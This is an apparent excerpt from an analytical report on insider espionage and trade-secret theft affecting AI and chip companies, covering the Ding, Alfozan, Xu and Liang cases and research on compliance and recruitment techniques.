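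The timing of his plans therefore became decisive. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria told prosecutors that it was very hard to work out what Ding had intended in April 2023 from what he did that September or October. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports two replies. Boome said that a jury could infer that Ding had the idea of working with state bodies as early as May 2022. Boome's colleague Molly Priedeman argued that the crime had continued until December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he was certainly seeking state customers. Chhabria answered that the theft had been complete in April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was a theft.

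On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. He said the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

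Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, Adams and Brown (2026) think that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken this kind of proof, presumably because it makes a long-standing plan to supply a state harder to believe.

Ding's fundraising supports Judge Chhabria's view of the timing. In April 2023, the last month covered by the charges, Ding and Yuan were pitching to venture capital firms. The meetings with state bodies came later, when Ding needed customers. But the judge decided only that no rational jury could have found the required intent beyond reasonable doubt. Ding may still have expected the state to be a customer in 2022, as anyone planning a supercomputing business in China might well have.

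### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports the amount as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. Only the written judgment can settle the discrepancy. Peter Williams received 87 months for two counts of the same offence, but he had sold what he stole.

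The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions restored, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the department said that Ding had stolen the secrets to benefit himself and Chinese technology companies, and it mentioned only his theft convictions. This was close to the government's original position. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, only with theft, and the US Attorney said in a Justice Department announcement that he had been working "to enrich himself" and two Chinese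 companies.

### Ambition to found a company

The wish to found a company does not fit neatly under any single MICE motive. Part of it is money, though probably not salary, because Rongshu's offer came to about $178,000 a year before the bonus, well below the usual pay for software engineers at large American start-ups. Shares could have been worth far more. MiraclePlus normally pays $300,000 for 7 per cent of a company, which would have valued Zhisuan at about $4.3 million when it had two full-time employees.

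Ego is also a plausible motive. Ding was a mid-level engineer whom several employers had turned down, yet his pitch to investors credited him with leading the design of Google's system. When an employee posted a photograph of the team on a train, Ding replied that such pictures would become "historical photos like Google or Apple". Priedeman told the jury that Ding had wanted more than his knowledge and experience could get him.

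Money and ego are hard to separate as motives in a founder, because success brings both wealth and status. Knowing whether Ding gave up a better-paid job to run his own company would help to separate them. He left a salaried post at Rongshu, but only after investors had failed to back the project, so he may have had little choice. He told FBI agents that he took the notes "only for my career". Judge Chhabria kept that interview out of the trial because the agents had not read Ding his rights. The remark was self-serving, but a career motive fits the rest of the evidence better than loyalty to any larger cause.

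The evidence that ideology motivated Ding is mainly what he wrote for people who could give him money or a post. An American founder who wanted a Pentagon contract would write about American leadership for the same reason. Ding's private messages are less patriotic. When a colleague, Wang Fei, brought up the hardships of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who left America for China in the 1950s, Ding replied, "Haha let's stop this topic right here." He may have been embarrassed, or he may have been afraid of leaving a record, since he had also told Wang that he would not dare go back to the United States for some time. He may also have been glad to help China. But unlike Klaus Fuchs, who offered secrets to the Soviet Union before anyone there could reward him, Ding is not known to have offered the Chinese government anything except a product he hoped to sell.

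There is no sign of coercion, and no intelligence officer or government recruiter appears in the case. Li was a commercial headhunter, and Yuan was a businessman with a job to fill. Ding first spoke to Yuan in the same month that he began uploading files, so the prospect of a job may well have prompted the uploads. But Yuan asked about Google's library three months later, and nobody is known to have asked Ding for files before he took them.

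### Foreign companies and foreign states

Walter Liew, a California businessman, sold trade secrets from the chemical company DuPont to state-owned companies in China. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017). Because his buyers belonged to the Chinese state, prosecutors did not have to infer a link to it from his later plans, as they did with Ding.

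Anthony Levandowski took files on self-driving cars from Google and left to found his own company, which Uber bought. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months in jail, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His theft was an ordinary business crime. Ding's ambitions were much like Levandowski's, and if Ding had started Zhisuan in California, few people would have looked for a political motive.

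The Chinese state owns, funds or buys from so much of the country's computing industry that selling to it is weak evidence of a founder's political motive. Suppose nine in ten founders with purely commercial motives would approach state bodies, and every founder who wanted to help the state would too. Learning that a founder had approached state bodies would then raise the odds of a political motive by only about a ninth. Evidence that he had turned down a better private offer, or had given the state something for free, would be a much stronger sign of such a motive.

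Theft for private gain can still harm national security. A government that funds incubators and buys from start-ups can benefit from people like Ding without recruiting them. The sanctions on Zhisuan required proof only that it had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, not that it had acted for the state.

Ambition is also a poor warning sign, since many engineers in Silicon Valley want to start a company. Well-known researchers can usually raise money on their reputations, and rich ones can use their own, so the temptation to steal may be strongest for someone like Ding, who lacked the reputation his plans required. Google could have noticed his conduct instead. He held an undisclosed post at another company and uploaded more than a thousand confidential files, and in December 2023 his laptop connected from China while his badge was being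 used to open doors in California.

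## The OpenAI recording case

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, was arrested on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room used by OpenAI's executives. The only known charge is interception of oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty. Unlike Linwei Ding, he has not been tried, and he is presumed innocent. Prosecutors have not alleged that Saudi Arabia, his home country, directed the recording.

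### The recorder behind the television

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against Alfozan, who is 35 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, in a room where meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The company concluded that someone had installed it on about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there.

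According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the complaint also cites questions he typed to a chatbot about building a recorder, and his repeated searches in a workplace tool for OpenAI's addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. On 5 October he allegedly entered the conference room and appeared to look behind the television. That day security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, identity card and a second, similar recorder.

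Some reports say he planted the device on 5 October, and a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the footage shows him doing so. But according to the complaint, OpenAI had found the first recorder five days earlier, so the footage probably shows the visit when he looked behind the television. Footage of him planting a recorder would be direct evidence of the crime, while footage of him looking behind a television would only support an inference that he knew a recorder had been there.

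### A charge that does not depend on motive

American wiretap law makes it a crime to deliberately intercept a private conversation with a device, or to try to. Prosecutors do not have to show why the person did it or who was meant to hear the recording. Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, so it matters whether Alfozan was in the meetings.

In a motion on 25 November, prosecutors said that investigators had found dozens of recordings, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many involved discussions that "may contain trade secrets", in the outlet's words. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. If this is accurate, whoever made the recordings probably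 meant to use them, but the transcripts could have been intended for a foreign official, a future business or that person's own use.

Prosecutors have left the motive open. In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they argue that the engineer's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve "his own business prospects", help a foreign government, or both. The complaint does not allege spying, but the Justice Department's announcement of the arrest quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on protecting American technology from "foreign threats".

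### The messages from a Saudi royal

The evidence about Saudi Arabia comes mainly from the bail dispute, in which prosecutors argued that Alfozan might flee. They say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he often exchanged WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on a forthcoming AI initiative. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) quotes a message from May 2026: "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors interpret as agreement. He also reportedly said he would have to wait until his stock vested before leaving. Focal News reports that he was also in touch with officials at the Saudi communications ministry.

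His lawyers reportedly say that OpenAI encouraged his Saudi contacts. That is plausible, since American AI companies were looking for customers and investors in the Gulf. If OpenAI knew about the contacts and wanted them, they are hardly suspicious in themselves. But OpenAI could have encouraged him to know people in the Saudi government without encouraging him to discuss a job there, and its encouragement would not explain a recorder.

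### The flights and the bail offer

Prosecutors say Alfozan had booked himself, his wife and their newborn son one-way tickets from San Francisco to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and son left without him. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that relays The Wall Street Journal, prosecutors said the Saudi government first paid for tickets for the wife and son. They did not take that flight, and a member of the Saudi military then booked them business-class seats to Qatar.

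The defence says that this man is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem and that she plans to return to support her husband. It is normal for a relative, whoever his employer is, to buy a ticket for a woman with a baby and a husband in jail. This does not explain the earlier tickets from the government, though a state might also help a stranded citizen without being interested in what her husband knew.

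The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to cover all of Alfozan's bail. On 19 October, Alex Tse, the magistrate judge, asked whether that would include $10 million and compared the offer to a blank cheque, according to 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026). Alfozan's lawyer replied that his client was a permanent resident and weeks away from citizenship. Tse ordered Alfozan held.

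The consulate's offer is weak evidence that Alfozan had worked for the Saudi government, because Saudi officials have paid bail for citizens accused of ordinary crimes. They did so for a student in Portland, Oregon, who was charged over a fatal hit-and-run and disappeared shortly before his trial in 2017. But the Portland case supports the judge's worry that Alfozan might flee, as does the case of Ali Alzabarah, who left Twitter and went to Saudi Arabia.

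### Release, and the attempt to reverse it

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison. Later that month his lawyers asked again for his release. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), they said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that the lawyers were treating an unfinished investigation as complete.

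On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay $500,000, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). This partly addresses the judge's earlier concern because, unlike a defendant whose bail is paid by a government, Alfozan would lose a large sum of his own if he fled and would leave his friends with a debt.

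The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The bail decision does not settle whether the engineer spied.

The next day, prosecutors asked a court to revoke the release, in the motion that described the dozens of recordings. The motion and the admission that the defence had reported may both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. A recording of a confidential meeting can contain a trade secret without proving that the person who made it meant to profit from the secret, which a charge of trade-secret theft would require. Prosecutors may also have found or analysed some of the recordings after making the admission.

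The court scheduled a hearing on the motion for 3 December. As of 5 December, the outcome was not widely known and no new charge had become public. Cedar News' *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that a trial is expected in January, though other coverage does not confirm this.

### What the messages can show

If the messages are genuine and the excerpts are fair, a powerful person offered Alfozan a job and appealed to his loyalty. The royal's remark that Saudi Arabia needed him combines patriotism with flattery, and the sender's rank may have given it extra weight. This fits Burkett's principles of liking and authority. But the appeal was for Alfozan to work in Saudi Arabia. In the published messages, nobody asks him to record anything, offers to pay for information or mentions the conference room.

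The reply "100" is even harder to interpret. Alfozan may have agreed wholeheartedly, or he may just have been polite to a royal whose compliment he could hardly contradict. Even if he sincerely agreed that Saudi Arabia needed him more, that would not show that he had accepted the job, and accepting it would have been legal.

The job offer could explain the alleged recording, because someone who planned to join a Saudi AI project might want to know what OpenAI's executives were discussing. Plans for his own business, worry about his position at OpenAI or curiosity about decisions that affected his shares could also explain it. The messages don't help much in choosing between these explanations, because an engineer with his background and employer could easily have received the same offer without recording anyone.

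Evidence connecting the recordings to a recipient, such as a request for a particular meeting or a transcript on someone else's phone, would strengthen the case considerably. A Saudi official's note allegedly matched Alzabarah's lookups at Twitter, but nothing similar about Alfozan is public.

### Shares as a reason to stay

Alfozan's reported remark about vesting is rare evidence of how shares might affect a foreign government's attempt to hire an AI engineer. Suppose another engineer receives shares worth $4 million, which vest in equal monthly instalments over four years, or about $83,000 a month. If she leaves after 15 months, she keeps $1.25 million and gives up $2.75 million. A government that wants to hire her before the four years are up must replace the money she would give up or offer something she values more.

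The hold grows stronger when the company does well. If the share price doubles, she would give up $5.5 million by leaving at the same point. Companies also often grant more shares before the first have vested, so leaving may always cost her money. Someone who says "when my stock vests" may have a firm date in mind, or may just keep putting off a person who would be awkward to refuse.

The planned flight makes Alfozan's remark harder to interpret. On 12 October he would have been at OpenAI for about 15 months, and on an ordinary four-year schedule most of his first grant would not have vested. He may have decided to give up the rest, been waiting only for a particular instalment, or intended to come back. Families with a newborn sometimes buy one-way tickets because they don't know how long they will stay, and a man weeks from American citizenship had a good reason to return. Prosecutors see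 the tickets as part of a plan to leave.

Shares that delay an employee's departure can both help and harm security. They give the employee more to lose by breaking the rules, but they can also keep someone who has already decided to work elsewhere at the company, with the same access as before, while the next employer stays in touch. Most people in that position do their jobs honestly until they leave. The main danger is that someone may use the wait to collect material for the next job.

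### How the labs have responded

AI companies were worried about spies before Alfozan's arrest. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its vetting of staff, required fingerprint scans to enter some rooms and restricted discussion of sensitive projects to people assigned to them. By late 2026 labs were also recruiting from American intelligence agencies, as Constantin reported, and building insider-risk teams, which look for signs that employees are misusing their access.

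Vetting is the measure least suited to allegations like these. It can reveal a false CV or an undisclosed employer, but a Saudi engineer who knows Saudi officials has nothing unusual to hide. American employers generally may not discriminate by national origin, and most private companies may not use lie detectors on their staff. Checks made when hiring also cannot predict whether someone will approach an employee later. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its share-listing filing when it warned of state pressure on staff.

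An insider-risk team might have had more evidence. Any new employee may look up the size of a meeting room or an executive's calendar. If the complaint is right, the unusual thing was the combination of those searches, the questions about building a recorder and the visits to a room where Alfozan had no business. A team can connect such records only if the company lets it see them, which means monitoring a lot of innocent activity. Employees who feel watched may be less willing to report an awkward approach from abroad.

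A rule about who may enter is not enough to secure a restricted area. The complaint says Alfozan entered the conference room even though it was off limits to him. Someone planting a hidden recorder has to be in the room only long enough to install and collect it, so locking the room and regularly searching it when it is empty matter as much as checking who attends the meetings. Government buildings that handle the most sensitive secrets also ban personal electronics, which would be a drastic change for a technology company.

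The allegations also point to a gap in security designed to protect model weights. In 2025 Anthropic described limits on how much data could leave its systems and a rule requiring more than one person to approve access to weights. Such controls make it harder to copy a large file, but they don't stop someone with a thumb-sized recorder from capturing a conversation about which research is working or what a company plans to build next.

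## The GE Aviation engineer: professional recognition as an approach

The published messages to Abdulrahman Alfozan contain no requests for information. The record is fuller for David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati. In 2017 a Chinese university invited Zheng to give a talk, and the money for it came from Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), which handles foreign intelligence. Xu later asked for GE's secrets, and an American jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to steal them. Prosecutors never charged Zheng. He was already working with the FBI when Xu made those requests, so the case is much better evidence of how Xu recruited people than of whether his approach would have worked.

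### The invitation to Nanjing

Zheng grew up in China and had worked for GE since 2012. He specialised in composite jet-engine fan blades, which are lighter than metal ones and which no other company could copy. In March 2017, Chen Feng, who said he ran international exchanges at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, contacted him on LinkedIn. Zheng later testified that the invitation flattered him, according to WCPO's *I know spying when I see it and this is spying*.

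In *United States v. Yanjun Xu*, the appeals judge Davis (2024) writes that Zheng agreed to speak during a trip to see his family. Zheng told Chen that he had to sign an agreement that would stop him discussing his work at GE or sharing its confidential information. He did not tell GE about the invitation, because the company had strict rules against speaking at foreign universities. According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), Chen then proposed that Zheng cover the latest uses of GE's signature material in engines, along with design and manufacturing methods. This topic was hard to reconcile with Zheng's conditions. Five days later Xu himself emailed Zheng, signing with Chen's name.

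Before he left, Zheng copied five GE training documents to his own laptop, although it was illegal to send them abroad without a licence. He testified that he wanted them to help him refine the talk. In Nanjing, Chen introduced him to Xu, who called himself Qu Hui and claimed to work for a provincial science association. They ate together before and after the talk on 2 June. Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for the talk and his expenses. Zheng earned $130,000 a year, so the full amount, including expenses, equalled about seven working days' pay.

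When Zheng had trouble projecting his slides, he let a student put a thumb drive into his laptop. It is unclear whether the student copied anything. But the Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* reports that Xu and his colleagues hacked or copied other guests' computers in hotel rooms while the guests were at dinner. They could therefore obtain secrets even from invited guests who never agreed to reveal any.

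After the talk, Zheng asked the university to delete his slides and sent a version with less information, according to a sworn statement by the FBI agent Bradley Hull. The original had included details of GE engines and the company's logo. WRTV's *Chinese spy sentenced to 20 years in federal prison* (2022) reports that prosecutors later said he had shared no protected information. The request suggests that he was uneasy about what he had done, though he may simply have been careful.

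### Why an invitation works differently from a bribe

Zheng only had to decide whether to give a talk, whereas someone who takes a bribe for a secret usually knows that he is selling it. He could accept the invitation, limit what he would discuss and still think of himself as loyal to GE. According to WRTV, court records show that he did not know the trip was part of an attempt to recruit him.

An invitation to lecture at a university also recognizes a person's expertise, whereas a stranger might offer money to anyone with the right password. This recognition can matter a great deal to engineers whose employers keep their best work secret, since few people outside the company can praise it. Xu's flattery was also largely true, because Chinese aviation experts did want to hear about GE's materials.

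Scientists regularly speak at each other's universities, and hosts often pay for travel and add a modest fee. A payment of $350,000 would probably have alarmed Zheng, so the small sum may have worked better.

By the time he flew home, Zheng had hidden a trip from his employer, taken restricted documents abroad and accepted money from a man he barely knew. An intelligence officer could have threatened to expose any of this, though Xu is not known to have done so. Xu's side had also collected more than 200 photographs of Zheng's family. WCPO's *People in intelligence like us* quotes Hull, an investigator, as saying in court that they could serve as "a manner of coercion" because Zheng still had relatives in China, but this was his inference about what Xu might have done next.

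### The requests that the FBI answered

On 1 November 2017 FBI agents searched Zheng's home and car. He agreed to cooperate, and they promised not to prosecute him. At their direction he told Chen and Xu that he would like to take part in another exchange. The Department of Justice says that agents posed as him in the messages that followed. Xu's requests then grew quickly:

| Date in 2018 | What Xu asked for |
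|---|---|
| 23 January | Information on "system specification, design process" |
| 4 February | A look at a list of detailed questions about composite fan blades |
| 5 February | A directory of the files on Zheng's company laptop |
| 28 February | The laptop itself, at a meeting in Europe |
| 5 March | Copies of the files on a portable drive |
| 10 March | More data, with "anything design related" acceptable |

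GE helped the FBI prepare the answers. Zheng's side sent Xu two pages with a confidentiality warning, and then a file directory from which GE had removed everything sensitive. Xu called the directory's contents "pretty good stuff". When Zheng told him some of the questions concerned commercial secrets, Xu replied that they would discuss it in person.

On 1 April 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium to meet Zheng, and Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague. The police found blank memory cards, an empty hard drive, $7,000 in envelopes and a handwritten list of questions about the fan blades.

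Zheng's replies after he began cooperating cannot show what he would have done alone. Before then, he had broken GE's rules, copied restricted files and accepted the money, but he had also told Chen what he could not discuss and tried to get his slides back. He might have given a second talk and stopped when Xu first asked for a document, or he might have found a reason to send it. Zheng testified that he felt flattered. He had avoided prosecution by cooperating, and flattery is a less damaging explanation than greed, but the small payment makes his account believable.

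The case of Arthur Gau, an engineer at Honeywell, better shows how such an approach could end if the FBI does not intervene. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Spy Wanted GE’s Secrets, But the US Got China’s Instead* (2022) describes how the head of a laboratory first invited him to the same university. Over time, Gau heard more often from a man with a vague administrative job there, who called himself Little Zha. FBI agents believe he was Xu's superior and later handed Gau over to Xu. According to WCPO's *GE Aviation leaders testify against accused Chinese spy* (2021), Gau testified that Xu paid for his ticket to China in 2017 and gave him $5,000 in cash for a talk. Gau had emailed the slides in advance, and they included data belonging to Honeywell. The FBI found him only after Xu's arrest, through a recording on Xu's phone. Gau pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence.

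His case shows that years of invitations can lead an engineer to hand over confidential material, but not how often they do. Xu and his colleagues invited many experts, and nobody has published a count of those who gave only an ordinary lecture.

### Conviction, appeal and exchange

Xu's lawyers called no witnesses. They described him as the victim of an FBI set-up and said cultural differences could explain his aliases. This is a weak defence of Xu, who had been hiding his identity from visiting experts since at least 2013, when he wrote to a colleague that "the customer doesn't know our identities". The FBI gave him an opportunity, but he chose what to ask for. GE had doctored the directory, but that did not matter because the charges about its fan blades were for attempted theft.

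On 5 November 2021 the jury convicted Xu of two counts of conspiracy and two of attempt, covering both economic espionage and trade-secret theft. A year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The judge estimated the harm Xu had intended at about $50 million, which assumed that a Chinese rival would take 1 per cent of GE's commercial engine business for one year.

On appeal, Xu objected to the testimony of James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA. Olson had told the jury that Xu's messages followed the usual recruitment cycle, and that by the time Xu asked for the laptop, he was treating Zheng as an agent who would produce secrets. Xu argued that Olson had in effect told the jury what Xu intended, which American rules forbid an expert to do. The appeals court disagreed in August 2024. Davis wrote that Olson had described behaviour typical of intelligence officers,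 and that the trial judge had in any case told jurors to decide Xu's intent for themselves.

Xu served only about six and a half years, counting from his arrest. Biden (2024) commuted his sentence in November 2024, which ended the punishment but left the convictions in place. The White House acknowledged granting clemency to Xu and two other Chinese nationals to free three Americans held in China, Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. One of the other two Chinese nationals, Ji Chaoqun, had compiled background reports for Xu on possible recruits while studying in Chicago. China said the United States had returned four people but did not name them, the Associated Press (2024) reported.

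### What the experiments on compliance found

Xu's growing requests look like a textbook use of commitment and consistency. Burkett reports that people in Cialdini's experiments who had agreed to one request became more open to later ones, but he gives no figures.

The best-known evidence that small favours lead to larger ones comes from two "foot-in-the-door" experiments that the Stanford psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. In the first, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours listing the household products in their cupboards. Freedman and Fraser compared these women with others who had only agreed to answer the questions, had only heard about the survey, or had received no earlier call. In the second experiment, people agreed to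 display a tiny sign about safe driving. Two weeks later a different person asked them to put a large, ugly one on their front lawn.

Cialdini and colleagues tested the opposite order, known as "door-in-the-face", in 1975. They asked one group of students to volunteer with young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused. They then asked the same students to help with a single two-hour trip to the zoo. They asked a second group only about the zoo trip, and described both tasks to a third group and let them choose.

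| Experiment | What came before the main request | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Household search, 1966 | Answered questions about soap | 53% |
| | Only agreed to answer questions | 33% |
| | Only heard about the survey | 28% |
| | No earlier call | 22% |
| Lawn sign, 1966 | Displayed a small sign on safe driving | 76% |
| | No earlier request | 17% |
| Zoo trip, 1975 | Refused the two-year commitment | 50% |
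| | Heard about both tasks together | 25% |
| | No earlier request | 17% |

Each group had only about two to three dozen people, and reviews that pooled many later studies found smaller average effects. But Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the zoo experiment in Germany and reported in 2021 that agreement rates were close to the original ones, and again highest among people who had first refused the larger request.

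These favours were far less serious than a crime. The women in Palo Alto risked a tedious afternoon and the students a dull trip to the zoo. Nobody had promised in writing to refuse, and nobody would go to prison for agreeing. Even so, almost half of the women who had answered the soap questions refused the search.

In the first experiment, answering the questions raised the odds of agreement about fourfold. If one engineer in 1,000 would hand over secrets when a stranger simply asked, the same increase would bring the number to about four. The effect could be smaller for a crime, because a warning label on a document reminds people what they are doing. It could also be larger, because an intelligence officer has months to work, while the experimenters had only a phone call. An experiment to settle this would be unethical. But a service that can invite many people may not need a high success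 rate.

Zheng's case supports some of Burkett's principles better than others. There is some support for liking, because Zheng said he felt flattered. Xu certainly tried to create a sense of obligation with the meals and the trip, and to borrow authority from a university and a science association. But apart from giving the talk, Zheng is not known to have done Xu any favour in return before the FBI stepped in. Xu's steadily growing requests show that he believed in commitment and consistency, but not that it worked on Zheng. On scarcity, Xu did the reverse of what Burkett advises, telling Zheng that they "really don't need to rush" because they would be doing business again. He also did not use the door-in-the-face method, since he put off Zheng's objection about commercial secrets and did not ask for less.

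### Invitations in AI research

AI researchers speak at conferences, review each other's papers and work with people at other institutions as part of the job. Tromblay (2025), writing for the think tank ITIF, says China's methods of economic espionage include technology transfer disguised as collaboration. Most collaboration is genuine, and a lab whose staff refused all of it would lose useful ideas and probably some of the staff.

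The $3,500 fee can't have meant very much to Zheng, so the same approach could also work on an engineer with $10 million in shares, to whom the fee would mean nothing. Wealth therefore offers less protection against this approach than against a bribe. Fame may protect better than wealth, because a well-known researcher already has more invitations than she can accept. Those most open to flattery are probably engineers who do important work that their company won't let them publish. Resentment at being passed over could make such an invitation even more attractive.

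AI secrets are also easier to reveal in conversation than the design of a fan blade. A useful secret may fit in a single sentence, such as which training method failed after months of work. Someone at a talk could ask about that without requesting any files, and the speaker might answer just to be helpful. An editor could draw out the same knowledge by asking a reviewer how a paper's method compares with the reviewer's own unpublished results. Joint projects are the hardest to judge, since partners have good reasons to ask for details.

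The first message to Zheng looked much like an ordinary invitation. The university was real, the subject was his own and the fee was modest. The proposed topic was a better clue, because it concerned GE's confidential methods more than anything Zheng had published. The clear signs came later, when Xu wanted internal files, agreed that Zheng should not send them by company email and suggested meeting in a coffee shop where other GE employees would not see him. An ordinary host can usually accept slides that the speaker's employer has approved, and has no reason to mind if the employer reads their correspondence. Xu might also have accepted approved slides as a way to meet Zheng, so an employer's approval of the talk would not make later requests safe.

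GE's strict rules may have made things worse. An engineer who expects a refusal has a reason to keep an invitation secret, and then can't report a strange request without admitting that he broke the rules. An AI company that approved most talks would hear about more of them, though more talks would also create more chances for a careless answer. It could lend speakers a laptop with nothing on it but their slides, and ask every speaker afterwards, whatever their background, who had paid and what people had wanted to know. Xu generally chose people with ties to China, but he also targeted a French manager at the engine maker Safran by having an insider at a Chinese plant put malware on the man's laptop.

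## Liang Mong-song: grievance and recognition among leading engineers

Yanjun Xu used recognition to try to win over an engineer. Recognition also mattered to Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese chip engineer who believed that his employer, TSMC, had taken it away from him. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those used to train AI. After it passed him over for promotion, Liang went to its Korean rival Samsung and later to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, both of which hired him openly. TSMC sued him in civil court, and no intelligence service appears in the case, so it is a commercial dispute, not a spy case. It is still useful evidence about motive, because Liang told a court how the slight had affected him and reacted similarly at another company years later.

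### Passed over at TSMC

Liang joined TSMC in 1992 with a doctorate from Berkeley. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015), a magazine article that draws on the confidential judgments, reports that he earned NT$626.9 million there over 17 years, or about $1.2 million a year at 2015 exchange rates. When TSMC overtook IBM with a new manufacturing process in 2003, his contribution ranked second only to that of Chiang Shang-yi, the head of research and development.

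Chiang retired in 2006, and TSMC split his job between two vice-presidents, Wei-jen Lo, who had come from Intel, and Jack Sun. It chose Sun because his broader expertise suited the work of combining several technologies. TSMC put Liang in charge of a programme to add value to older types of chip. He later testified that the company had "frozen out" and demoted him, which left him feeling "cheated, insulted and completely unappreciated by my superiors".

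This testimony helped Liang argue in his defence that TSMC had deprived him of proper work and should not be able to stop him finding it elsewhere. Chiang's recollection is more independent. He told Chen he thought Liang had high hopes of getting one of the two posts. But the decision may not have been Liang's only reason for leaving, since he stayed for more than two years after it. Lo was promoted, but he too eventually joined a competitor, Intel. TSMC sued him over the move in November 2025 and said it was highly likely that he had leaked secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025).

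Liang resigned in February 2009, saying he wanted to teach and spend time with his parents. TSMC held back half of the shares he had received as bonuses, and he would lose them if he joined a competitor within two years. Six months after resigning, he was a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University, a Samsung-backed university in South Korea. When TSMC warned him in 2010 that he might forfeit the shares, he replied that he would never do anything to let the company down. TSMC believed him and paid him more than NT$100 million (about $3.2 million) for the shares in three instalments. In July 2011, two months after the last payment, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's chip division.

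The shares may therefore have delayed his formal move, but TSMC argued that he had begun helping Samsung much earlier. He had spent 340 days of one 630-day period in South Korea, although he taught only one three-hour course a week. TSMC also found that he had been teaching at a college inside a Samsung factory complex, where his ten students were experienced Samsung employees.

### What Taiwan's courts found

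TSMC asked the courts to bar Liang from disclosing its secrets, from giving Samsung information about TSMC's research staff, and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The trial court granted the first two requests. It refused the third because his two-year non-compete agreement had expired, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a summary by a Taiwanese law firm. An appeal court also granted the third request in May 2014, and the Supreme Court dismissed Liang's appeal in August 2015. No Taiwanese court had previously stopped a former executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement had expired.

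The firm's headline goes further than the ruling, because the courts did not convict Liang of leaking anything. In *不可避免揭露原則於我國實務之發展*, a review of the case, the Taiwanese judge 呂 (2026) explains that the appeal court relied on a law that lets judges prevent the misuse of secrets as well as stop it. The court found it hard to imagine that Liang could do his job at Samsung without using TSMC's secrets, and accepted that he might already have done so, or at least very probably would. Those findings justified a temporary ban but fell well short of proof that he handed over a particular secret.

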